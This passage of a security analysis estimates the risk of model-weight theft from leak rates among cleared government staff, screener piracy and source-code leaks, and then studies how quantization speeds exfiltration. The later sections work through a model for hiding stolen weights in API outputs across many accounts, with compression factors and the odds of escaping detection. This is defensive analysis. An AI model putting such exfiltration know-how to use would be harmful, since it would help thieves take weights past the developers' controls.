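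Senators warned against hoarding information again. The Markle Foundation's task force on national security argued that WikiLeaks was no reason to share less about terrorism, because wider sharing had helped officials respond to new threats. The harm from sharing too little is harder to measure than the damage from a leak, since nobody publishes a list of the reports that analysts needed and never received. The House committee estimated that the government had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars repairing the damage from Snowden's leak and would eventually spend billions.

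The new controls on SIPRNet did not stop Snowden, who copied from other networks, including JWICS, where the State Department had moved its cables for safety. The House committee thought that requiring two people to copy files to removable media, and blocking such media for staff who did not need them, would have greatly reduced what he took or stopped him altogether. The Pentagon had described both measures to senators more than a year before he began copying.

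The government then cut the number of people with clearances by more than 635,000, or 12.3 per cent, in the 2014 fiscal year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (2015). Most of those who lost clearances had no access to classified information, and the number of people with access fell by only 164,000. Taking a clearance away from somebody who never uses it does little to prevent leaks, though it saves the cost of vetting them.

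After Edward Snowden's leaks, the NSA planned a list of improvements that included reducing the number of privileged users and the number of people authorised to transfer data. In August 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had not effectively reduced either number and had not consistently secured the server racks in its data centres.

Teixeira's unit encouraged its computer specialists to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why the networks mattered. The inspector general called this improper and said the practice made it harder for colleagues to question what a specialist needed to know. Some staff believed that anyone with a Top Secret clearance and a JWICS login could read whatever they found there. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, from staff sergeant to colonel, according to Defense One (2023).

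### A leak rate per cleared person

The simplest estimate divides three leakers by the number of cleared people and the 14 years from 2010 to 2023. With 4 million people, that is 3 ÷ 56 million, or about 5 leakers per 100 million cleared people per year. Using about 4.5 million, the average of the published counts between 2011 and 2021, lowers the rate to 4.8.

That figure includes more than a million people who held a clearance but could not see anything secret, and many others who could read a document but had no way to copy thousands. Nobody has published how many people could copy in bulk, so the last two rows of the table use SIPRNet's computers as a stand-in, with one person for each machine. The higher estimate counts all 220,000 computers, and the lower counts the 26,000 or so that could still write to removable media after the changes. These rows leave out Teixeira, who worked from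 notes and paper.

| People counted | Number | Leakers | Leaks per 100 million people per year | Chance of a leak in a year among 1,000 such people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for a clearance | 4.5 million | 3 | 4.8 | 0.005% |
| In access | 2.95 million | 3 | 7.3 | 0.007% |
| In access at Top Secret | 1.25 million | 3 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Able to copy in bulk, high guess | 220,000 | 2 | 65 | 0.07% |
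| Able to copy in bulk, low guess | 26,000 | 2 | 550 | 0.55% |

The choice of denominator changes the rate by a factor of more than 100. The rate in the last row is close to Grimes's lowest, about 4 in a million, but partly by coincidence, because both rest on guesses about how many people could have leaked. The second and third rows apply the 2019 counts to all 14 years, which adds a smaller error.

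Chance adds more uncertainty. If three leaks occurred, the long-run average for such a period could plausibly be from 0.6 to 8.8 leaks, so the true rate could be as low as a fifth of the one in the table or nearly three times as high. The rates also depend on who counts as a major leaker. Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, was convicted in 2022 of giving the agency's hacking tools to WikiLeaks. Including him would raise the first three rates by a third and the last two by half.

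### How far the rate applies to weights

The bulk-copying rows are the relevant ones for a developer, because a thief has to take the whole model. Even the highest rate in the table, 5.5 in a million, is much lower than the 1 in 10,000 per engineer in the earlier worked examples. Part of the gap exists because the earlier rate also covered engineers whose accounts a thief takes over, whereas Manning, Snowden and Teixeira all took the material themselves.

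A classified document can be useful on its own. By August 2016 the press had published or referred to less than 0.1 per cent of the documents Snowden removed, and the House committee still described the damage as massive. The same fraction of a 2 TB model is 2 GB of numbers that do not run. A developer therefore has until the last part of the model leaves to stop the theft, whereas the first document Teixeira posted was already a leak. After WikiLeaks, the Federation of American Scientists could reasonably take comfort from the fact that more than 99.9 per cent of classified documents don't leak, but a developer cannot, because its most valuable secret is a single file.

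Two of the three methods would have failed because a model is too large. Teixeira could not have typed out or photographed one, and Manning would have needed almost 2,900 ordinary CDs to copy a 2 TB model. Snowden's method might have worked. If his documents averaged 1 MB each, which is only a guess, he removed about 1.5 TB in ten months, or 5 GB a day. At that rate, copying a 2 TB model would have taken a little over 13 months. Size therefore protects the weights only where something, such as an output-rate limit, caps how fast data can leave.

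Cleared staff are also vetted more thoroughly than most employees of technology companies and risk long prison sentences, which suggests that a developer's staff might steal more often. But few of the developer's employees would have a whistleblower's reason to take weights. The three cases don't show which effect is larger.

The rate also counts only people who gave themselves away. Manning confided in somebody, Snowden went to journalists and Teixeira posted to a chat group. A spy does none of these things. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, sold secrets to Moscow on and off for more than twenty years before his arrest in 2001. For the true rate in the table's last row to reach 1 in 10,000, about 36 bulk thefts would have to have occurred in those 14 years, 34 of them still unknown to the public. That seems like a lot, though Hanssen avoided arrest for longer than 14 years.

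## Leaks of film screeners and proprietary source code

Governments mostly share secrets with people they have vetted, but film studios send complete films to thousands of award voters and critics without vetting them. Software companies sometimes give other firms their source code, the human-readable text of a program. Researchers and hobbyists have counted leaked films since 2003, so films are better than most secrets for testing whether a file is more likely to leak when more people hold it.

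### Where pirated films came from

A screener is a copy of a film that a studio sends to award voters or reviewers. Studios often ship these discs before the film's general worldwide cinema release, according to the BBC's *How the Oscars became high season for film piracy*.

In *Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in the Movie Production and Distribution Process* (2003), Byers, Cranor and colleagues tried to find out where pirated films came from. They listed the films that had been in the American box-office top 50 between January 2002 and June 2003, and removed those that had opened abroad first or had incomplete data, which left 312. They searched a website that indexed pirated copies on file-sharing networks, downloaded about 5 per cent of each copy and had people watch the samples. They obtained 285 playable samples of 183 films.

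They attributed a copy to an insider if it met any of five conditions:

- It appeared before the film reached cinemas.
- It showed unfinished editing, such as a microphone hanging into the picture.
- It carried a studio's text or a visible watermark.
- It combined a good camera recording of the screen with sound taken straight from the projector, and appeared before the film was on sale.
- It clearly came from a DVD or videotape that was not yet on sale.

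By these rules, insiders had leaked 220 of the samples, or 77 per cent. "Insider" here means anyone in the chain except the final customer, so it includes projectionists, DVD factory workers and shop staff. Only 35 samples carried a watermark or studio text, so the result depends mainly on dates. Some shops sold DVDs early, so a few of the "insider" copies may have come from customers. Other errors lowered the figure, since pirates removed studio text and the index often listed a copy days or weeks after it first appeared.

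More films leaked as more people got access to them, until the DVD release. Of the 312 films, seven were on the index before they reached cinemas and 163 before they went on sale as DVDs. The figure of seven is probably too low, because the index usually left out poor copies, and the MPAA, the studios' trade association, counted 28 films recorded with camcorders at advance screenings in less than a year. Only 5 per cent of the films already out on DVD first reached the index after their DVD release, when anyone could buy or rent a perfect copy. About 41 per cent of the 312 films never reached it, although all were popular.

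Demand may explain part of this. Byers and colleagues gave figures for 15 studios. The eight whose films averaged more than $50 million in earnings had 111 of 160 films (69 per cent) on the index, and the other seven had 53 of 97 (55 per cent). But a successful film also plays in more cinemas and sells more discs, so demand and breadth of distribution increase together.

The studios' attempts to restrict copies don't settle the question either. Sony cancelled test screenings of *Men in Black 2*, and the film did not appear on the index until 126 days after its release. Byers and colleagues thought the precaution might have prevented an early leak. But very few films were on the index before release, and the average sample appeared after 100 days, so the film might have appeared just as late without the precaution. Disney sent voters videotapes instead of DVDs for two films, and no marked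 screener of either turned up in the study. Unmarked DVD copies of the films appeared 27 and 37 days before the discs went on sale, apparently from DVD production or distribution.

### A watermark leads to one voter

In 2003 the MPAA tried to ban screeners, but the ban did not last. Instead, the studios put an identifying mark on every tape they sent to members of the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, who vote on the Oscars. The Academy made its members sign a pledge not to share the tapes, and members who broke it could be expelled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suspected Movie Pirate Arrested*.

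In early January 2004, Warner Bros. told the FBI that people could download *The Last Samurai* and *Mystic River*. The marks on seven films led investigators to one Academy member, the actor Carmine Caridi, who admitted sending his tapes to Russell Sprague, a man in Illinois. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chicago Man Arrested for Criminal Copyright Infringement* (2004), Caridi had supplied Sprague with about 60 films a year for at least three years. Caridi said he had done so for five years and thought Sprague was just a film buff. Agents seized hundreds of screeners and copying equipment from Sprague's home. The U.S. Department of Justice (2004) announced that Sprague pleaded guilty in April to reproducing and distributing more than 200 screeners, and that the Academy had by then expelled Caridi.

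Caridi had passed films on for years without getting caught, and investigators identified him in the first season when every tape was marked. The marks did not protect the films he had already sent, but they cut off the supply of 60 more the next year.

They did not end leaks by other people. By January 2006 copies of *Syriana* and *Memoirs of a Geisha* were online with the studios' messages to voters still visible on screen, as Boing Boing (2006) noted. By then the studios had also tried encrypted discs that worked only in special players issued to voters.

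A mark shows whose copy leaked but may not identify who leaked it. In 2015, marks on a pirated copy of *The Hateful Eight* led the FBI to the office of a film company's co-chief executive, according to TechCentral's *Piracy and Hollywood* (2016). Several people may handle a disc in an office. Contractors can also make copies before a film reaches any recipient. In a case related to Sprague's, prosecutors found illegal copying at the duplication firm Lightning Dubbs but no evidence that its managers knew about it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

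Pirates can also try to remove the marks. An unfinished version of *The Hulk* reached the internet two weeks before its release in June 2003. An employee of an advertising firm had given a tape to a friend, who passed it to Kerry Gonzalez. Gonzalez used software to black out the security tags before posting the film. Byers and colleagues reported that studio officials still identified the source from what was left of the tags.

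### Baio's counts of leaked screeners

Andy Baio, a writer and former chief technology officer of Kickstarter, has tracked online copies of Oscar-nominated films since 2003. The table compiles his figures as various outlets reported them. Some date from the day of the nominations and others from around the ceremony, so small differences between years mean little.

| Awards year | Nominated films leaked as screeners | Nominated films leaked in high quality from any source |
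|---|---|---|
| 2003 and 2004 | 89% | – |
| 2007 | 29 films | – |
| 2010 | 14 of 34 (41%) | – |
| 2011 | 38% | 66% |
| 2012 | – | 92% |
| 2015 | 33% | – |
| 2019 | 7 films | about 90% |
| 2021 | 3 films | 100% |
| 2022 | 3 films | 88% |

The figures for 2003, 2004 and 2015 come from Techdirt's *Analysis Of Pirated Oscar Movies Shows They're Almost All Available… In HD* (2015), and those for 2007 and 2019 from TorrentFreak's *Oscars Screener Leaks Drop to All-Time Low*. The peak of 29 films came three years after the Caridi case, so one publicised arrest and expulsion apparently did not deter other voters for long.

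*Pirating the 2011 Oscars* (2011) attributed part of the later decline to watermarks and prosecutions, and noted that nobody needs to leak a screener once a retail DVD is available. The 2011 figures allow a rough correction for that. Screeners of 38 per cent of the nominated films had leaked, and another 28 per cent of the films had leaked only from retail discs. If pirates ignored the screeners of that second group because they already had better copies, excluding those films raises the screener leak rate to 38 out of 72, or about 53 per cent. That is still well below 89 per cent, so some of the early decline was probably real.

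By 2019 the fall in leaks had several possible explanations that were hard to separate. The pirate group EVO told TorrentFreak that the protection on the screener it copied that year had been "a nightmare to crack". Another group, Hive-CM8, had released most of the leaked screeners in recent years and had lost its list of contacts along with its website. If a handful of groups publish nearly all the screeners, a setback to one of them can reduce leaks enough to look like better security across the industry.

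### What streaming changed

More than half of the films nominated in 2022 had premiered on a streaming service, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirated Oscar Screeners Have Become a Rare Breed*. Pirates usually have a high-quality copy of such a film on the day it appears, so a screener is useful to them only before then. A screener of *The Power of the Dog* leaked in September 2021, apparently from a film festival, before the film came out on 1 December.

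Streaming therefore reduced the number of leaked screeners but kept few films off pirate sites. When the studios seemed to be winning against screener leaks, Boing Boing (2012) quoted Baio's verdict that they had "won the battle and lost the war".

Showbiz411's *Oscars Academy Won’t Be Showing Oscar Nominated Films in Their Screening Room* suggests that Academy members now watch most of the films at home on the Academy's own app. They can still record a film, but they no longer have a disc to lend. This resembles API access to a model, except that a recording of a film is nearly as good as the file, while a log of a model's answers is not a copy of the model.

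Screeners still leak occasionally. EVO stopped releasing screeners in late 2022, around the time of enforcement action against the group. TorrentFreak reported that two new screeners later appeared within minutes of each other, including one of the Oscar-nominated *September 5*.

### Windows code at a partner

In February 2004, part of the source code for Windows 2000 and Windows NT 4.0 appeared on the internet. Microsoft (2004) said that nobody had breached its network and that the leak was unrelated to the official programmes through which customers, partners and governments could read its code.

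The files suggested that the leak came from Mainsoft, a software firm that had worked with Microsoft since 1994 and had access to Windows code. Mook (2004), in *Windows Source Leak Traces Back to Mainsoft*, counted 30,915 files dated 25 July 2000, apparently from a computer that Mainsoft used for development. Thurrott (2004), in *Microsoft updates code leak statement, fingers Mainsoft*, reported that Microsoft had acknowledged Mainsoft as the source. Mainsoft's chairman promised to cooperate but did not explain what had happened. The security researcher Chris Wysopal told eWeek that someone had probably broken into a badly secured machine.

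If Wysopal was right, the theft did not require anyone at Mainsoft to be dishonest. The files were about three and a half years old when they appeared, which suggests that Mainsoft's copy had been available to steal for a long time. Many other Microsoft partners had access to Windows code, but Microsoft did not say how many, so outsiders cannot calculate a yearly leak rate per partner from this one leak.

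The code was only a small part of Windows, and Microsoft said it was not enough to build a running version, according to Directions on Microsoft (2004). It could still help people look for flaws. Within about a week, Microsoft was investigating reports of an attack on the version of Internet Explorer that came with Windows 2000.

### Code that nobody had shared

Later thieves often took code directly from the company that wrote it. In February 2022 a group called Lapsus$ broke into the chip company Nvidia and claimed to have taken about 1 TB of data. Nvidia confirmed that the thieves had employees' login credentials and some proprietary information. A month later the same group published about 37 GB of Microsoft's source code, including parts of the search engine Bing. Microsoft said the group had taken over a single account and that Microsoft's security team had interrupted the intrusion.

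In January 2023 somebody posted about 45 GB of source code from Yandex, a Russian internet company, online. Yandex denied being hacked, and press reports attributed the leak to a former employee. In October 2025 F5, which makes equipment that manages network traffic for large organisations, disclosed that state-backed hackers had spent a long time in its systems and taken some of the source code for its main product. The hackers did not post the code, so the public learned of the theft only because F5 announced it.

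A company can also publish its own code by accident. In March 2026, a routine release of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, included a file that let anyone reconstruct much of the program's source code. Anthropic blamed human error. The release contained no model weights.

The film industry had a similar experience in late 2014, when hackers attacked Sony Pictures itself and five of its films leaked, including *Fury* and *Annie* (Tribbey, 2015, *Awards Screeners on Disc 'Alive and Well'*). Sending fewer screeners would not have prevented these leaks.

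### Does breadth predict leaks?

In these cases, the number of people who receive a film only weakly predicts whether it leaks. In 2010 Academy members received screeners of 30 of the 34 nominated films, and only 14 leaked, according to /Film's *Fewer Oscar Screeners Leaked Online This Year Than EVER Before*. Roughly the same voters had all 30 films, so the number of recipients cannot explain why some leaked and others did not. Demand might explain the difference, since the Los Angeles Times (2008) noted that pirates seemed to prefer blockbusters to critics' favourites, especially period dramas. In 2015 the most popular nominee on pirate sites was a *Hobbit* film, with more than two million downloads in a week, according to TorrentFreak's *95% Of Oscar Contenders Leaked on Pirate Sites Already*.

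The decline over time shows how much the other factors matter. Suppose a studio sends each nominated film to 5,000 voters, a round number for illustration, and each copy is an independent risk. The formula for separate copies then gives the chance per copy that would produce Baio's figures:

| Awards year | Share of films leaked as screeners | Chance of a leak for each copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 and 2004 | 89% | 1 in 2,300 |
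| 2010 (films sent as screeners) | 47% | 1 in 8,000 |
| 2022 | 9% | 1 in 53,000 |

With the same number of copies, the chance of a leak per copy fell by a factor of about 23. Sending each film to twice as many voters would have raised the share of leaked films from 47 to 72 per cent in 2010, and from 9 to 17 per cent in 2022. In this model more copies still mean more leaks, but watermarks, pirates' contacts and the availability of better copies together made a much larger difference than any likely change in the number of voters on the mailing list.

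The assumption that copies leak independently is also wrong, as Caridi's case shows. If one of 5,000 voters passes on every film they receive, every film leaks. If each copy instead had an independent 1 in 5,000 chance of leaking, only 63 per cent of films would leak. Halving the mailing list at random would give the studios an even chance of dropping that voter and stopping all the leaks, but otherwise would stop none. A studio should therefore count recipients rather than copies, since sending 60 films to a careful voter adds little risk, while a careless one would leak them all.

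The source-code cases show that a file can leak even when access is restricted to a company's own staff, but they don't show that sharing it adds no risk. Thousands of companies keep their code in-house and never suffer a known leak, and nobody has counted them. A fair comparison would need leak records over the same years for two groups of equally valuable files, one shared with partners and one not. No such data appear to exist for source code.

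### Films, code and weights compared

The closest parallel with model weights is that an outside recipient with a complete file can leak it, however good the owner's security is. Examples include Mainsoft in software, Caridi in film and the Miqu leak in AI. The developer's best response is probably to let a partner's staff use the model without holding the file, as the Academy's app does for films, although some customers will not accept that.

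Traceable copies are most useful when the same people receive one valuable file after another. A developer that gives each partner a distinguishable copy could, after a public leak, stop sending new models to the partner responsible. But this works only if someone finds the leaked copy. Investigators could trace Caridi because copies of his screeners were online for anyone to examine. If an intelligence service ran a leaked model in secret, the mark would probably go unseen.

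Far more people can use a stolen film than a stolen model. A 90-minute film is up to 4.7 GB at full DVD quality, and pirates in 2003 usually compressed it to one or more 700 MB files that an ordinary computer could play. A 2 TB model needs something like the two eight-chip servers in the earlier example. Caridi could believe he was doing a film lover a favour, but few employees have friends who would want to run such a model at home. The need for this hardware probably prevents most casual leaks of the kind that troubled the studios, but it protects much less against states and companies that already own the hardware and would pay far more for a model than a pirate group pays for a film.

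Byers and colleagues described the studios' task as delaying leaks rather than preventing them, because distribution creates many high-quality copies and any one of them can leak. Delay is still very valuable to a studio because demand tends to be highest for new films. Models also lose value as better ones appear, and a thief gains little from stealing one when an equally good model is free. If downloadable models trail the leading ones by four to six months, as AISI estimates, a developer has to keep a leading model secret for months, whereas a studio may need only weeks. Weights that give their owner an unusually dangerous ability would need protection until a downloadable model had it too.

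Part of a program's source code can be useful to a thief even if it does not run, as the reports about Internet Explorer suggest. Interrupting the intruders in 2022, after they had taken 37 GB, therefore helped Microsoft less than it would have helped the owner of a half-copied model, because an incomplete model is less useful. But thieves do steal large amounts of data. If Lapsus$ really took 1 TB from Nvidia, the theft was as large as a model with 1 trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each.

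## Whether quantized copies are easier to steal

Developers quantize models to save memory, storing each weight in fewer bits, and some now publish their largest models only in that form. A quantized model takes less time to transfer and less hardware to run. How much this helps a thief depends on whether transfer time or hardware was an obstacle.

### Rounding weights to 4 bits

Computers usually store weights as floating-point numbers, which use separate bits for the sign, the order of magnitude and the digits. A 32-bit number uses 1, 8 and 23 bits for these (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026). Four bits can represent only 16 values, so quantizing to four bits replaces each weight with one of those values and stores a shared multiplier, called the scale, that fits them to the range of the weights.

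A 4-bit grid consists of the whole numbers from −8 to 7. For the six weights 0.42, −0.17, 0.06, −0.70, 0.31 and −0.02, the largest absolute value is 0.70, so a scale of 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10 makes them all fit. The software divides each weight by the scale, rounds the result and stores it. When the model runs, the software multiplies each stored number by 0.10 to approximate the original weight.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.10 | Stored 4-bit number | Weight the model uses |
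|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 4.2 | 4 | 0.40 |
| −0.17 | −1.7 | −2 | −0.20 |
| 0.06 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.10 |
| −0.70 | −7.0 | −7 | −0.70 |
| 0.31 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.30 |
| −0.02 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.00 |

At 2 bits, the grid has only four points. *GSQ* (Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues, 2026) used −2, −1, 0 and 1. With a scale of 0.35, the six weights become 0.35, 0, 0, −0.70, 0.35 and 0. Two different weights are now identical, three have become 0, and the average error has tripled from 0.02 to 0.06.

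The scales take up space too. A 16-bit scale shared by 128 weights adds 0.125 bits to each, so a "2-bit" model uses about 2.13 bits per weight. Better methods do more than round each weight to the nearest grid point. The method from Dadgarnia and colleagues runs sample text through each part of the model and chooses the grid points and scales together to change that part's output as little as possible.

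A model with 1 trillion parameters takes 2 TB at 16 bits, 1 TB at 8 bits and 0.5 TB at 4 bits. Real files are somewhat larger because developers keep the parts most sensitive to quantization at higher precision. Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes about 594 GB at 4 bits, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), while an earlier version at 8 bits took just over 1 TB.

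### What a model loses at each precision

Reducing a model's weights from 16 bits to 8 usually has almost no effect on its accuracy. In *Any-Rate* (2026), four models kept more than 99.5 per cent of their 16-bit accuracy at 6 and 8 bits. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found 8-bit models within 2.5 per cent of the original in most cases. At 4 bits the loss depended heavily on the method and the task, though it can be small. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters at several precisions and found no drop larger than 3.1 percentage points.

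Quantization harms difficult reasoning more than general knowledge. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 lost a large part of its score on a mathematics competition when quantized to 4 bits. The 30-billion-parameter version lost less than 4 points on most reasoning tasks.

Accuracy losses grow faster below 4 bits. The table gives the average scores that Dadgarnia and colleagues measured for two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 on five multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. The second column shows how large a trillion-parameter model would be at each precision.

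| Bits per weight | Size of a trillion-parameter model | Score, 8 billion parameters | Score, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 73.7 | 79.0 |
| 3.13 | 391 GB | 72.3 | 78.0 |
| 2.13 | 266 GB | 68.6 | 75.6 |
| 1.71 | 214 GB | 63.4 | – |

At about 2 bits, the larger model lost 3.4 points and the smaller one lost 5.2. *Towards Green AI* also found that larger models tolerate quantization better, and attributed this to redundancy among their parameters.

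The quantization method matters as much as the number of bits. GPTQ, an older and widely used method, left the 8-billion-parameter model with a score of 37.5 at 2.25 bits, barely above the roughly 35 expected from guessing. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama on questions about patient records. The model answered 95.3 per cent correctly at 16 bits and 92.1 per cent at 4 bits, but only 65.1 per cent with an 8-bit method. A related model fell from 94.8 to 11.2 per cent at 8 bits. A thief who compresses the weights badly before taking them out would have to steal them again to recover the lost precision.

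The largest model tested was Kimi-K2.5, also from Moonshot AI, with a trillion parameters. Dadgarnia and colleagues cut it from 4.5 bits per weight to 2.13. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 89.3 to 76.6. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 61.4 to 69.4, although the original scored lower in their tests than in Moonshot's. They attributed the drop in science partly to their sample text, which was mostly mathematics and code. When they used more varied text for a later version of the model, the gap was much smaller.

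Low precision can also make a model slower to reach an answer. In Q2_K, the format of the smallest Miqu file, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote about two-thirds more text on the GPQA questions, and its score fell from 58.4 to 46.5. Dadgarnia and colleagues raised the score to 50.9 in the same format by choosing better grid points.

### Models that start at 4 bits

Some developers avoid most of the loss in quality by preparing the model for rounding. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* describes quantization-aware training, which uses rounded weights in the last stage of training so that the model adapts to them. The company quantized only the mixture-of-experts blocks, where the model uses a few of its specialised parts for each token. All its published scores come from the 4-bit version.

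Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters. The company released it on 27 July 2026 in a 4-bit format, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. At 4 bits, that many parameters take up about 1.4 TB, compared with 5.6 TB at 16 bits. The 805 GB DeepSeek-V4-Pro checkpoint also works out at about 4 bits per weight.

Anyone who steals the serving copy of a quantized model gets the same model that customers use. The developer may keep a more precise checkpoint for further training, and a thief who wanted to develop the model might prefer that one. But 4-bit copies are good enough for a lot of serious work. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) used public 4-bit copies to study the inner workings of two models, with 671 billion and 1 trillion parameters, because those copies fit in the memory of the available chips.

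### RAND's allowance for compression

RAND advised companies in 2024 to assume 4-bit weights when they set output-rate limits, even if the model uses more bits. It also warned that part of a mixture-of-experts model, perhaps 25 per cent, might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. Because people would probably find other ways to shrink the weights, RAND recommended treating their effective size as at most a tenth of their size in memory, and preferably less.

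A tenfold allowance reduces the 2 TB model to 200 GB. The two specific savings together reduce it further, since 4-bit weights take 500 GB and a quarter of them takes 125 GB, a sixteenth of the original size. Under the cap of 20 GB a year in RAND's example, a thief would need 100 years to take out 2 TB, ten years for 200 GB and a little over six for 125 GB.

Assuming a fixed compression ratio works poorly when the model in memory is already at 4 bits. Compressing a 500 GB copy tenfold would leave 50 GB, or 0.4 bits per weight, far below the 2.13 bits at which Dadgarnia and colleagues tested a trillion-parameter model. A developer that states its assumption in bits per weight avoids counting the saving from quantization twice. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that an attacker cannot steal more than 10 GB of data from a data centre that lets only 10 GB out. It is still uncertain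 how much of a model would fit within such a cap.

### How long the transfer takes

In January 2026 Brown and colleagues modelled how compression changes the chances of a thief who is already inside the servers but cannot carry anything out of the building. The weights have to leave hidden in the model's answers to customer accounts that the thief controls. The time this takes, in days, is:

T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

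Stealing the weights takes T = cM/(ENs) days, where M is the model's size in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of the output that can carry stolen data. If the defenders have a constant chance p of noticing the theft each day, the thief finishes undetected with probability (1 − p)^T.

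Brown and colleagues based their figures on GPT-4, which they assumed had 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits, or 28.8 trillion bits. A customer who uses only text receives about ten pages a day, or 240,000 bits. Brown and colleagues assumed the thief could use up to 200,000 accounts and up to a tenth of their output, so at most 4.8 billion bits, or 600 MB, can leave each day. Stealing the whole model then takes 28.8 trillion ÷ 4.8 billion = 6,000 days, more than 16 years. If p, the daily chance that the theft is stopped, is 0.1 per cent, the chance of finishing is 0.999^6,000, or 0.2 per cent. Stealing a file 32 times smaller takes 188 days, and the chance of finishing rises to 83 per cent.

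The same formula gives the results for less extreme compression:

| Bits per weight | File size | Days to take it out | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.6 TB | 6,000 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 900 GB | 1,500 | 22% |
| 2 | 450 GB | 750 | 47% |
| 1.15 | 259 GB | 431 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 113 GB | 188 | 83% |

Ordinary 4-bit quantization multiplies the thief's chances by about 90, and compressing the model further multiplies them by less than four. So compression helps this thief even if the most ambitious claims about how far a model can shrink are wrong.

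How much compression helps a thief depends on how much data the service sends out, and it helps most when the service sends only text. If the average customer also receives one image a day, stealing the uncompressed model takes only 118 days and succeeds 89 per cent of the time. Compressing the model by a factor of 32 cuts the time to less than four days, which fits the abstract's claim of a reduction "from months to days". If each customer also receives half an hour of speech, even the uncompressed model can be stolen within six days.

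Several of the assumptions favour the thief. The 200,000 accounts and the one-tenth share are upper limits. With 20,000 accounts, or with a 1 per cent daily chance of detection, the 83 per cent falls to about 15 per cent. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that their formula does not raise the chance of detection when the thief is more active. It also leaves out the computing needed to compress the weights on the victim's machines, which the defenders might notice.

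The formula also assumes that the thief controls whichever machine answers each account. In a fleet of 300 replicas that share the traffic evenly, a thief who controlled only one would handle about 1 in 300 of the answers and would need 154 years instead of 188 days. If a shared weakness let the thief into every replica, the time would return to 188 days. A larger fleet gives this thief more machines to break into, but each one handles a smaller share of the answers.

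If thieves have a 1 per cent chance of breaking in during a year, the exposure from this route is about 0.002 per cent without compression and 0.8 per cent with it.

### Testing the claim of 16 to 100 times

Brown and colleagues claimed that attackers could compress weights by a factor of 16 to 100 "with minimal trade-offs". Serving software has to run a compressed model quickly, but a thief can accept a file that takes a lot of work to restore. The proposed method replaces short runs of weights with entries from a shared list of patterns. After the theft, the thief rebuilds approximate weights from the list and trains the model a little more to repair the damage from compression.

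The test used two versions of the model Qwen2. Scores are the percentage of MMLU exam questions answered correctly. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Uncompressed | Mildest compression | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 56.5 | 55.5 at 2.03 bits | 54.9 at 1.15 bits | 48.4 at 0.58 bits |
| 7 billion parameters | 70.5 | 65.5 at 3.01 bits | 61.2 at 2.26 bits | 48.5 at 1.52 bits |

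The smaller model kept nearly all of its MMLU score at 1.15 bits per weight, a compression of about 14 times, which Brown and colleagues rounded up to 16. MMLU may understate the loss, because the same model became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, giving the correct next token about a third less probability on average than the original did. The test closest to the factor of 32 in their time model was at 0.58 bits per weight, where the score fell 8 points.

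The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.52 bits, about half of its lead over guessing. One likely reason is that it was retrained on 50 million tokens, against 1 billion for the smaller model, or about 93 times less per parameter. The larger model also had more knowledge to lose. The two explanations are hard to separate because nobody has published a run of the larger model with the full amount of retraining.

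A comparison with AQLM, an existing method for serving models, suggests that the thief's special method is worth the trouble mainly under the heaviest compression. On the larger model, the two scored almost the same at 3.01 bits (65.5 and 65.6) and at 2.26 bits (61.2 and 60.3). At 1.52 bits, the thief's method scored 48.5 and AQLM 34.0, both far below the original model's 70.5.

The upper end of the claimed range comes from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Brown and colleagues compressed its weights to 0.1 bits each, making them 160 times smaller, and found that the rebuilt weights were still numerically close to the originals. They did not test the compressed model because they lacked the computing resources. Small errors in the weights do not guarantee that the model still works, and at 0.1 bits per weight, all 70 billion parameters would have to fit into 875 MB, little more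 than a CD holds. An earlier workshop version by Brown and Mazeika, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, claimed compression of only up to 16 times.

Large models may compress better than Qwen2 did. Brown and colleagues found that the errors shrank as models in the same family grew, which fits the results for Llama 3.1. For now, the evidence supports compressing large models by a factor of four with little loss, or about eight with moderate loss. The factor of 14 has worked in only one small model, and 100 is a guess. A defender should still plan for more than eight, because methods improve and a thief might accept a worse model.

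Retraining also costs money. Brown and colleagues used about 0.01 per cent of the text that went into training Qwen2. The same share of the $78 million reported for training GPT-4 would be less than $10,000, though a larger model might need a larger share. Getting the hardware is harder, because training the model at full size takes several times more memory than running it. A thief who steals an extremely compressed copy therefore spends less time on the network but needs more chips afterwards.

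### Three thieves

The table shows how quantizing the trillion-parameter model from 16 to 4 bits affects a thief who can carry a disk out of the building, one who has to use the network, and one who lacks the machines to run the model. The disk writes 1 GB a second, and the network thief can send out 600 MB a day, as in the text-only example.

| Thief | At 16 bits (2 TB) | At 4 bits (0.5 TB) |
|---|---|---|
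| Has a disk | 33 minutes to copy | 8 minutes to copy |
| Limited by the network | 3,333 days, 4% chance of finishing | 833 days, 43% chance of finishing |
| Lacks hardware | Needs two servers with eight 192 GB chips each | Needs one such server or two powerful desktop computers |

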